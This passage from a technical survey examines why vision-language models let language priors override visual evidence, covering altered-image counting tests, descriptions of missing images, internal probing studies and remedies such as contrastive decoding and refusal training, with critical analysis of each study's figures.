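Vision-language models learn from far more images and captions than COCO contains, so they are less likely to overfit to a few stock phrases. But their language models also have strong priors from their training text. A model can learn from text alone that chickens have two legs and that the American flag has 13 stripes. Unlike the habits of COCO's annotators, these priors are true of the world, so a model that relies on them will usually be right but will go wrong when a picture shows an exception.

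More data won't necessarily remove this kind of error. Nearly all the chickens in a larger collection of text and photographs will also have two legs, so the extra data mostly reinforces the prior.

### Familiar things with one detail changed

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested how models respond when a picture contradicts a well-known fact. They changed one detail of a familiar subject, for example by giving a bird a third leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe. After checking the images by hand, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

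On unaltered pictures, all five models recognised the subject and gave the right count every time. On altered pictures, they were usually wrong:

| Subject | What changed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | one row or column more or fewer | 2.3% |
| Car and shoe logos | the number of stripes, circles or other parts | 6.1% |
| Flags | one star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% |
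| Patterned grids | one cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Optical illusions | the correct answer reversed | 23.7% |
| Chess sets | one piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |

These figures average about 13%. The published average is 17% because it includes answers about unaltered optical illusions. About 76% of the models' answers matched the usual fact, such as two legs for a bird.

The perfect score on unaltered pictures doesn't prove that the models can count, since a model can answer "two" for a chicken without using the picture. Many of the changes also add or remove just one item, so a model that miscounts by one can give the usual number and appear to be relying on prior knowledge.

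Vo and colleagues have some evidence that the errors aren't just miscounts. When they removed the background from the altered pictures, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of answers that matched what is usually true fell from 76% to 35%. They conclude that the background encourages the usual answer, though a plain background may also make things easier to count. Most answers were still wrong. Two models trained to count averaged only 36% on the altered pictures, while people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

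Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" above the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. Asking the models to double-check their answers or rely only on the image hardly helped. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5 and Grok-4, which did similarly badly.

The patterned grids show that not all of these errors come from language. Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so the models' training text couldn't have described them, but 43% of the answers still matched what the pattern in the surrounding cells would predict. The rest of a picture can therefore mislead a model too.

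### Describing an image that nobody supplied

Taking away the image shows what a model produces from text alone. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) does this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images on 20 topics, from X-rays to paintings. One question asks what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, but the model receives no X-ray. The researchers call it a mirage when a model describes the missing image without expressing doubt.

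The tested models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number plate of a car that didn't exist and counted 98 people in a missing photograph of a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

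The researchers got the 60% figure by having GPT-5 judge the answers. It counted every answer as a mirage unless the answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The figure therefore measures how often models gave no such warning. An answer from general knowledge could count even if it described nothing visual, although the researchers added "Answer based on the image" to the more ambiguous questions.

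Models also scored surprisingly well on standard tests of image understanding when the images were removed. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six such tests, and on average the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 got 76% right with images and 48% without, or 63% of its usual accuracy.

It would be a mistake to conclude that images contribute only 20% to 30% of what these models can do. The measure is

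$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

and it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. On a test of yes/no questions, a model that gets 75% right with images would keep two-thirds of its accuracy by flipping a coin. GPT-5.1's 48% on MMMU-Pro is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but the wording of a question can give away the answer, and models may have trained on some of the test questions.

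In one experiment, researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. It outperformed the leading vision-language models on new questions from the same collection and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the test's wording contains clues to the answers. A request to describe a photograph usually contains far fewer clues, so we can learn more from these results about such tests than about captions.

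Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests they tried. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did better without this instruction in 23, worse in five and equally well in two. The researchers suggest that when a prompt implies that an image is present, models draw on associations that they don't use when guessing. That is possible, but the comparison covers only one model, and the instruction to guess also asked it to explain its choice. They acknowledge that they haven't identified the internal mechanism.

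### How a mirage differs from a hallucination

Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations. In their terms, a model hallucinates when it adds a false detail to an otherwise valid task, such as an extra object in a description of a real photograph. In a mirage, the task itself rests on a false premise, because the model was given no image. A mirage can still contain the correct answer to a test question.

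When a model describes an image it was never given, known as a mirage, it has only the request and the words it has generated so far, so the description comes from the language prior alone. The same kind of prior may contribute when a model adds a suit to a photograph of a man in a jacket, but the photograph also provides evidence against the suit. A model can avoid mirages just by detecting that the image is missing, and developers can train it to decline in such cases. To avoid adding the suit, it has to give the visual evidence enough weight. A model could do well at one and badly at the other, so a mirage rate can't be used to estimate how often it adds false details to real photographs.

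Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of the same behaviour when the image is present. They asked two open models several versions of each question, with and without the image. They labelled a response given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words when the image was missing, and "non-mirage-like" if the model instead said it couldn't answer.

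They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict these labels from the models' internal values when the image was present. On pairs of similar questions about the same image, one kind of probe was right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another kind, which used the difference between the two examples in a pair, was right 71% to 97% of the time. A classifier that used only the text of the answers did worse than the probes trained on these pairs.

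Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from clues in the text and another in which it forms an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist. The labels also allow a simpler explanation. A model might use an X-ray properly when it has one and guess the same answer when it doesn't, and its response to the X-ray would still be labeled mirage-like. The probes may therefore partly detect which questions a model will answer without an image.

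### When the model misses the detail

A model that describes a five-legged dog as having four legs may have failed to detect the extra leg, detected it but given the usual answer, or followed a suggestion in the prompt. There is some evidence for each explanation.

The best evidence that current models perceive images poorly comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with images, and tested 18 models. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% right on a single try, but 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models were errors of visual perception. The most common were mistakes about a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounts (23%).

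Only 8% of the wrong answers answered the familiar version of a question, such as the textbook answer to a riddle whose key detail had changed. If the language prior were the main problem, one might expect a much larger share.

Extra reasoning also did little for visual questions. Kelly and colleagues gave a model credit for a question only if it answered four versions correctly, four times each. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. We would expect this result if the model had never extracted the necessary detail from the image.

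However, the 73% figure depends on the mix of questions. Many asked for exact positions or counts, and few used an image that contradicted a well-known fact. Another AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned the causes by comparing each answer with the question and the image. A second model agreed with it in 84% of cases, but neither had access to the internal workings of the model that made the error. The label "visual perception error" therefore describes the wrong answer but doesn't establish why the model gave it. A model that detected the dog's fifth leg and still answered "four" could be given the same label.

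*HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

### When the model has the detail but gives the usual answer

Researchers can test this explanation by examining a model's internal values. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. When a model answered "yellow", they checked whether information about the blue colour had reached its language model.

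Models encoded the colour of a blue banana even when they answered "yellow". Simple classifiers could identify the colour from early layers with an AUROC above 86%, and they were about equally confident whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". The difference between a model's internal values for the blue banana and for an ordinary yellow one was also similar in both cases. Vo and colleagues got a comparable result in their leg-counting test, where a classifier trained on the image encoders' output was 95% accurate.

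These results make it unlikely that the encoders simply lose the information. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Not Blind but Silenced* that visual information survives inside the model but the language prior suppresses it. But a classifier trained to find one detail may detect it in the model's internal values even when the model itself can't use it, so the presence of that information doesn't show that the model perceived it in any useful sense.

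Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then tried to show cause and effect. While a model processed the image of the blue banana, they replaced the internal values at one layer with those from the image of the yellow banana. This switched between 60% and 84% of the outputs from the unusual colour to the usual one. This shows that the answer depends on the visual information at that layer. But a model with perfect vision should also answer "yellow" if it receives the values for a yellow banana, so the experiment can't explain why the model sometimes answers "yellow" when it has the values for a blue one.

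They also report that a model's success depends on how far the score for "blue" exceeds the score for "yellow" at the last layer, not on how strongly earlier layers represent the colour. The dependence on last-layer scores is true almost by definition, since the model normally outputs the word with the higher final score.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, instead asked models about what they had perceived. In one of their pictures, women are playing football on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model has to fill in what the women are playing. From the sentence alone, "volleyball" is the likely word. The researchers looked at cases where a model kept its wrong text-based answer after receiving the image, and asked it three kinds of yes/no question:

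- whether football was being played, which the four models in this comparison answered correctly 64% to 93% of the time;
- who was playing which game, which they answered correctly 74% to 89% of the time;
- whether the women were playing volleyball or the men football, which they answered correctly only 16% to 30% of the time.

A model that tends to answer yes, as LLaVA did on POPE, would produce this pattern without perceiving much, because the correct answer is always yes for the first two kinds of question and always no for the third. The results therefore don't establish that the model perceives the image well and then makes a bad decision.

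A stricter comparison includes only cases where a model answered all of these questions correctly. In these cases, the five models compared chose the right word 93% to 98% of the time when the language prior was weaker and 90% to 96% when it was very strong. So a strong prior can still lead to a wrong word even when a model has answered every visual question correctly, but this was uncommon in this test.

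### Which part of the network favours the wrong answer

In *FADE*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to find where the language prior enters the calculation. In each layer of a transformer, attention brings in information from other positions, including the image, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Earlier research had linked feed-forward networks to stored facts, which makes them a plausible source of the prior.

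For each part of a layer, the researchers measured how much it changed the model's score for a word, written $\Delta$. They then compared the right answer with the wrong one:

$$C = \Delta(\text{right answer}) - \Delta(\text{wrong answer})$$

$C$ is positive when this part favoured the right answer and negative when it favoured the wrong one. They computed $C$ for LLaVA-1.5 on 50 of POPE's hardest yes/no questions about objects. On average, attention favoured the right answer by 1.2 when the model was right and by 0.8 when it was wrong. The feed-forward networks in layers 16 to 22 favoured the right answer by 8.4 when the model was right, but the wrong answer by 3.5 when it was wrong.

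Guo and colleagues conclude that attention gathers the visual evidence and these feed-forward networks introduce the language prior. The measurements support a narrower claim. The model got only ten questions wrong, and since attention did not favour the wrong answer in those cases, the feed-forward networks are the likely source of the errors. They may have been adding a language prior, but they may also have misinterpreted the visual information that attention brought in. They also gave the most help when the model was right, so they aren't simply a source of error.

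The researchers' remedy, also called FADE, reduces the feed-forward output at a chosen layer. If $\tilde h$ is the vector after attention, the layer's output becomes

$$h = \tilde h + (1-\alpha)\,\text{FFN}(\tilde h)$$

where FFN is the feed-forward network. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = 1$ the feed-forward output disappears. The method needs no training and made LLaVA-1.5 only 3% slower. Its effect on image descriptions varied widely:

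| Model | Descriptions with a false object | With FADE |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 63.4% | 49.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 57.8% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 49.8% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| InternVL3 | 29.2% | 31.0% |

The gains were small for most models, and InternVL3 got worse. LLaVA-1.5 also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present (78.7%, down from 80.6%). If these layers mainly added unwanted priors, reducing their output should have helped more consistently. The best $\alpha$ also varied by task, from 0.02 for a broader set of visual tests to 0.6 for POPE's yes/no questions and 1.0 for descriptions. Feed-forward networks evidently do useful work that the method can damage.

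### When the prompt suggests the answer

The wording of a request can greatly affect how often models produce mirages, or descriptions of images they were never given. Telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence raised most mirage rates to between 90% and 100%, perhaps because the instruction implies that there is some evidence. Chat applications detected missing images more often than the same companies' APIs, but this advantage largely disappeared when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

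*Prior Directions* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that contradict a real image. Four open models were given 1,257 tasks based on screenshots of professional software. In each, the model had to choose which of four areas contained a particular item. Some prompts also gave a false location, either tentatively or as fact, while others included irrelevant text.

The false location turned a right answer into a wrong one in 4.1% to 33.5% of all tasks, depending on the model and the wording. Irrelevant text did so in only 1.5% to 3.7%. When the false location caused an error, the model chose that location in 69% to 99% of cases. The content of the text therefore mattered much more than its presence.

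This is also the clearest evidence that a model can have the right visual information and still give the wrong answer. Each model had already found the item in the same screenshot, so poor perception can't easily explain why it changed its answer. A few of the original answers may have been lucky guesses, but irrelevant text should have changed those about as easily.

Gong and colleagues restored the right answer in 60 of 66 cases by subtracting part of the difference between a model's internal values for the false prompt and those for the irrelevant one. This suggests that the false text hadn't erased the visual information. The method isn't a practical remedy, because it requires a second run with a harmless prompt.

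Models make such errors even without a misleading prompt. When asked neutral questions about altered animals and logos, they still usually gave the familiar number.

### Whether larger and newer models do better

In the tests with unusual colours, larger models generally did better. The 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 gave the visible colour a higher score than the usual one in 58% of cases, and the 26-billion-parameter version did so in 87%. For Qwen2-VL, the figure rose from 75% with 7 billion parameters to 96% with 72 billion. LLaVA-1.5 stayed at 91% when its size nearly doubled. Fang and colleagues likewise found that larger models were better at using the image to correct a misleading expectation.

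Vo and colleagues found signs of the opposite among the Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models, where the larger ones tended to do worse on altered pictures and gave the usual answer about 1.26 times as often. The results may differ because the tests need different kinds of visual information. The colour of a whole banana is easy to extract, so a larger model may mainly get better at using it. An extra leg or stripe is easier to miss, and when that happens, a larger model's greater knowledge of the usual number may do more harm than good.

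Some recent models have improved quickly. On the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, scored by the strict method, results rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. These gains show that the errors aren't a fixed limit of this kind of model, but we can't tell from them whether the newer models extract more from an image or rely less on what is usual.

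## Ways to make captions depend more on the image

Weakening a captioning model's language prior or giving visual evidence more weight makes its captions depend more on the image. Some remedies target one kind of error or one part of the system. The Equalizer and guided attention work on gender words, LIBRA edits finished captions, and FADE reduces the output of certain layers. Researchers have also tried broader changes to the training captions, how a model picks each word, and what it does when an image can't support an answer.

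### Swapping object names in the training captions

If dogs often appear with frisbees in the training captions, one way to weaken the association is to add captions in which dogs appear with other things. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, automated this for COCO:

1. The captioning model gets the names of the objects in the image as an extra input. In training these labels come from COCO's annotators, and afterwards from an object detector.
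2. A program removes the adjectives attached to objects, so "a small black cat" becomes "a cat". Many adjectives wouldn't suit the replacement object.
3. The program replaces one object in both the caption and the labels. "A person is playing with a dog" might become "a fork is playing with a dog".
4. The model trains on original and altered captions in roughly equal numbers.

The program can pick the new object at random or favour rare pairs. Suppose frisbees make up 40% of the objects that appear with dogs and clocks make up 1%. If the program favours rare pairs, it is 40 times as likely to pick a clock as a frisbee. A third version also updates the counts after every swap, so that the swaps don't make new pairs too common.

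The table shows the results of the third version for UpDn and for AoA, a transformer captioner.

| Version | UpDn: captions with a false object | UpDn: CIDEr | AoA: captions with a false object | AoA: CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.1% | 108.4 | 9.1% | 111.0 |
| With object labels | 6.4% | 112.7 | 7.1% | 110.0 |
| With labels and swapping | 5.9% | 110.7 | 6.2% | 111.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the labels, which cover the same COCO categories that CHAIR counts. This overlap makes the result look better than it would on a wider range of objects. Swapping helped more when the labels were perfect, lowering AoA's hallucination rate from 4.4% to 2.7%.

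Swapping changes the label and the caption but not the photograph. The model is therefore given a photograph of a person with the label "fork" and trained to write "fork", which teaches it to rely on the label more than the picture. Biten and colleagues confirmed this by removing one input at a time. When UpDn had only the labels, swapping cut its rate of captions with false objects from 35.8% to 20.2%. When it had only the visual features, the rate rose slightly, from 9.2% to 9.8%. Swapping therefore makes captions depend more on the labels the detector assigns to the image, and it can't stop the model from describing a suit that isn't there if the detector has no label for suits or jackets.

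### Visual contrastive decoding

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) changes how a model picks words without changing the model itself. The model processes both the original image and a copy covered in random noise. In the paper's example of a black banana, more noise made "black" less probable and favoured the usual colours, yellow and green. The model's output for the noisy image therefore shows roughly what it would write without clear visual evidence.

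The method subtracts the noisy scores from the clear ones. A score, or logit, is the number that a model converts into a word's probability. If $s(w\mid I)$ is the score of word $w$ with the clear image and $s(w\mid \tilde I)$ its score with the noisy one, the new score is

$$s_{\text{new}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,s(w\mid I) - \alpha\,s(w\mid \tilde I)$$

The strength $\alpha$ is usually 1. In the made-up example of the man in a jacket, the earlier words favoured "suit" by 5 to 1 and the image favoured "jacket" by 3 to 1, so "suit" won by 5 to 3. Suppose the noise hides the clothes completely and leaves only the 5-to-1 prior. The new odds of "suit" against "jacket" are the square of the clear odds divided by the noisy odds:

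$$\frac{(5/3)^2}{5/1} = \frac{5}{9}$$

"Jacket" now has a probability of 64%, and the caption is right. The subtraction leaves the prior in place and counts the visual evidence twice, since $5 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac59$.

Now suppose the man is wearing a suit, but poor light makes it look more like a jacket, again by 3 to 1. The model's numbers are the same as before. Ordinary decoding correctly produces "suit", but the subtraction changes it to "jacket".

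If the 5-to-1 prior and the 3-to-1 evidence are both accurate, "suit" is right for five of every eight such photographs, so the subtraction corrects three captions and spoils five. If suits are only twice as common as jackets, it corrects three captions for every two it spoils. This method should help when a model's prior is too strong or the model gives the image too little weight, and hurt accuracy when the model already balances the two well.

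Subtraction can also promote implausible words. A word with a probability of 0.1% for the clear image and 0.0001% for the noisy one would overtake "suit", even if "suit" had a probability of 40% for the clear image and 50% for the noisy one. Leng and colleagues therefore exclude every word whose probability for the clear image is less than a tenth of the top word's.

### Whether the subtraction reduces hallucination

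Leng and colleagues reported F1 gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE, the test with yes/no questions about objects. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) traces such gains to two other causes.

Subtracting the scores a model gives for a noisy image shifts its answers towards "yes", because noisy images make models answer "no" more often. On POPE's random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" only 39% of the time, although half the objects were present, and the shift raised its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On questions from another dataset, GQA, the model already answered "yes" too often, and its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Simply changing the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close gave a higher accuracy on the COCO questions, 89.6%.

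The other cause is the rule that excludes improbable words. In one example, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. If it samples from these probabilities, it will sometimes give the wrong answer, "yes". The rule removes "yes" because it is less than a tenth as probable as "no", so the model always answers "no". Picking the most probable answer would do the same without any subtraction.

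The subtraction didn't help with captions. When the model always picked the word with the highest score, contrastive decoding raised the share of captions with a false object from 21.6% to 25.4%. With random sampling, the rule alone lowered the share from 23.2% to 22.4%, but adding the subtraction raised it to 25.8%.

Yin and colleagues conclude that contrastive decoding does not reduce hallucination, but their evidence doesn't rule out every version of it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, tested four versions with questions about 2,000 COCO images, each with five possible objects to choose from. They measured how much the subtraction changes the gap between a true word and a false one:

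$$\text{change in gap} = \alpha\,(\Delta_{\text{true}} - \Delta_{\text{false}})$$

A word's $\Delta$ is its score with the normal input minus its score with the altered one. The score of "jacket" rises relative to that of "suit" only if "jacket" has the larger $\Delta$. A true word that the model would have predicted even with the altered input can have a small $\Delta$, so its score can fall relative to that of a false word. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 on questions with one right answer.

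| Method | Altered input | Accuracy | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Accuracy with $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 71.1% | – | – | 71.1% |
| VCD (Leng and colleagues) | a noisy image | 69.2% | 62 | 100 | 63.3% |
| ICD | a misleading instruction | 77.5% | 135 | 8 | 83.2% |
| SID | a few image parts that got little attention | 81.5% | 288 | 81 | 77.2% |
| AvisC | image vectors altered according to attention | 83.1% | 255 | 15 | 87.2% |

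Some versions do favour the true object, but the gains don't always carry over to other models. For example, ICD lowered the accuracy of the larger InstructBLIP model from 21.8% to 12.8%.

The subtraction complicates captioning because it changes every word, not just object names. In a separate test with random sampling, all five methods produced descriptions with more adjectives, numbers and similar words. To see whether such words lead to false objects, Chen and colleagues had a model continue the opening of a description. Adding descriptive words but no new objects to the opening raised the share of continuations with a false object from 20.0% to 31.7%. The share of mentioned objects that were false hardly changed, so the continuations may just have mentioned more objects.

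### NoLan: a correction that varies from word to word

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, remove the image altogether instead of adding noise. They also vary the strength of the subtraction at each step, depending on how much the image changes the model's predictions:

$$\alpha = 0.8\left(\tanh\frac{1}{\gamma} + 1\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how much the image changes the word probabilities, using the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. When the image changes them little, $\alpha$ is close to 1.6, and it falls towards 0.8 as the change grows. In the suit example $\alpha$ is about 1.6, which raises the probability of "jacket" to 78%.

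The reasoning is that a model whose predictions barely change without the image is probably relying on its language prior. In LLaVA-1.5's answers on POPE, the probabilities with and without the image were more alike when the answer was wrong than when it was right. But they are also alike when the image confirms what the words suggest, as when a man in a suit is wearing one. The strength, $\alpha$, also differs little between wrong and right answers. At the average differences that Ren and colleagues report, it would be about 1.59 for wrong answers and 1.45 for right ones.

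They argue that the language model causes most hallucinations, because a test of the image encoder correctly identified whether an object was present in 83% of the cases that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong. Their other figures for this test weaken the argument. A precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3% imply that the object was present in about 82% of these cases, so always answering "present" would have done almost as well. When the object was absent, the test still reported it as present about 85% of the time. The language prior may still be strong, but the encoder may also have contributed to many of the false objects.

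LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's random, popular and adversarial COCO questions was 83.3%, 81.9% and 79.0% when it drew answers at random according to their probabilities. NoLan raised these scores to 87.1%, 85.8% and 83.8%. But when Yin and colleagues had the same model always pick its most probable answer, it scored 87.1%, 85.8% and 83.6%. The two studies' settings may differ slightly, but nearly all of NoLan's gain here could come from making the answers less random.

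On MMHal-Bench, whose 96 questions are more open-ended, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 76% to 68%, or by about eight answers. The baseline was again random sampling.

### Teaching a model to decline

Contrastive decoding always produces an answer, even when there is no usable image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trained models to recognise such cases. They trace mirages, the confident descriptions of missing images, to the usual training loss. A model that answers questions as well as possible without the images has a higher loss than one that also uses them, and the difference is

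$$L_{\text{text only}} - L_{\text{best}} = H(A\mid Q) - H(A\mid Q,I)$$

$H(A\mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and $H(A\mid Q,I)$ is the uncertainty given both the question and the image. If the question alone nearly determines the answer, the model can ignore the image and still predict the answer almost as well. Ordinary training data also contain no examples with missing or wrong images, so the model never learns how to handle them.

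Their method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the connection between the image encoder and the language model to match each question with its own image rather than four wrong ones. The second trains small additions to the language model on four versions of each question:

- with the right image, where the target is the normal answer;
- with a blank image, where the target is a statement that the image is blank;
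- with a wrong image of the same kind, such as another chest X-ray, where the target is to decline;
- with an unrelated image, where the target is also to decline.

Ahmed and colleagues tested 15 trained versions of ten models on 1,000 new questions. Before training, the models answered 45.0% to 88.2% of questions paired with a blank or wrong image as if the image supported the answer. After training, they did so for 2.9% to 18.1%. Another AI model judged the answers, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it counted too many such answers, so the true rates are probably lower.

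For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on unrelated ones. It fell only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images of the same kind. These same-kind images are more like the case of the false suit, because the model can't tell from the general type of scene that the detail it needs is missing.

The training also makes models wrongly decline to answer about some valid images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined for 2.6% of them before training and 14.8% afterwards, though the later figure varied from 3.5% to 25.0% between runs. One version of InternVL3 declined for 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

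The wrong images were essential to the result. In a separate experiment, training on only valid images raised Qwen's mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. When the training also included questions that couldn't be answered from the valid image, the rate was still 77.3%. A model therefore needs training examples that pair the same question with an image that contains the answer and with one that doesn't.

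It is less clear that this training would stop a model from describing a suit that a real photograph doesn't show, because a request to "describe this image" can be answered from any photograph. The training made no reliable difference on HallusionBench, which tests how models use images they are given.

### Averaging over the person's gender

*Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses stereotypes by comparing the words a model would choose for the person in the image with those it would choose if the person had another gender or race.

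It doesn't edit the photograph. The researchers first train simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors for 1,000 faces from each group, which gives a direction in those vectors that corresponds to gender, for example. The program then shifts the vectors for a new image along that direction and runs the language model on both versions. At each word, it finds the layer where the two versions disagree most and combines their scores $s$ and $\hat s$:

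$$s_{\text{new}}(w) = a_w\,s(w) + \hat a_w\,\hat s(w), \qquad a_w + \hat a_w = 1$$

The weights depend on how uncertain each version's prediction of the word is. Suppose the choice is between "suit" and "jacket", and "suit" has a probability of 60% in the original version and 20% in the shifted one. With equal weights, the combined probability of "suit" is about 38%, so the program writes "jacket".

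On 700 photographs of people in seven occupations, the method reduced the difference in stereotyped words between descriptions of men and women by 38% on average across three models. The difference in positive tone fell by 66%.

The averaging can make a description more balanced without making it more accurate, because it doesn't check which word fits the photograph. In one published example, the original description of a female chief executive mentions a brown jacket and a white shirt. The debiased version drops the word "attractive" but changes her clothes to a pink and white outfit, so at least one of the two descriptions must be wrong about what she is wearing.

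The shift also does not change the words already written. If the caption begins "a man in a", both versions have the same text before the next word, so any preference for "suit" that comes from the word "man" remains.

### Whether general remedies reduce social bias

None of the papers on these methods reports results for both hallucination and social bias. The Equalizer reduced gender errors but made the wording of captions more stereotyped, which shows why results for one can't substitute for results for the other.

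The formulas suggest that subtracting the text-only scores could have mixed effects. After "a man in a", the text-only run includes the word "man", so the subtraction should make an unsupported "suit" less likely. But when the model chooses the gender word itself, any cues from the surroundings come from the image, so the method would count them twice.

Take a person in a kitchen whose gender isn't visible. In the COCO images that Burns and colleagues used, the overall odds are 3 to 1 in favour of "man", and the kitchen triples the odds of "woman", which makes the two equally likely. If the kitchen counts twice, the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of "woman":

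$$\frac13 \times 3 \times 3 = 3$$

This is a prediction and not an experimental result, but a test that measured only false objects would miss such a change.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Extra training | Extra work for each image | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-name swapping | yes | an object detector | CIDEr falls by 2 points for UpDn, compared with labels alone |
| Visual contrastive decoding | no | a second run with noise | more captions with false objects in Yin and colleagues' test |
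| NoLan | no | a second run without the image | InstructBLIP misses more real objects |
| TIDE | yes | none | refusals on valid images |
| Counterfactual ensemble decoding | only simple classifiers | a second run with shifted vectors | 42% more time |

Objects that a caption leaves out are easy to overlook, because a caption that mentions less has fewer chances to be wrong. On POPE's random COCO questions, NoLan raised the share of InstructBLIP's "yes" answers that were correct from 81.7% to 96.3%, but the model confirmed only 74.2% of the objects that were present, down from 79.2%. Object-name swapping may also make captions less detailed, because the altered training captions have fewer adjectives.

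Running the language model a second time for every word roughly doubles its calculations, although a computer can do some of them at the same time. Counterfactual ensemble decoding took 7.8 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 5.5 for the original model. Asking the model to rewrite its answer without bias took 10.2 seconds and reduced stereotyped wording less than the counterfactual method did. Someone who can use a model only through a company's API can't apply a method that changes the model's internal vectors.

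After training, developers can reduce false refusals by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one test by Ahmed and colleagues, this cut refusals on valid images from 29.2% to 10.0%, but the mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. The better setting depends on the use. Someone who wants a holiday photograph described may prefer fewer refusals, but a false answer about a missing X-ray could do serious harm.

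Gains on one benchmark may not carry over to another, though TIDE lowered the mirage rate from 38.0% to 5.2% without reducing accuracy on MMStar, a set of questions it hadn't trained on. Xiao and colleagues chose the strength of their correction separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the test data. In one of their tests, tripling the lowest strength reduced bias further, but raising it to the maximum brought some of the bias back. Developers would therefore probably have to tune the strength on their own images.
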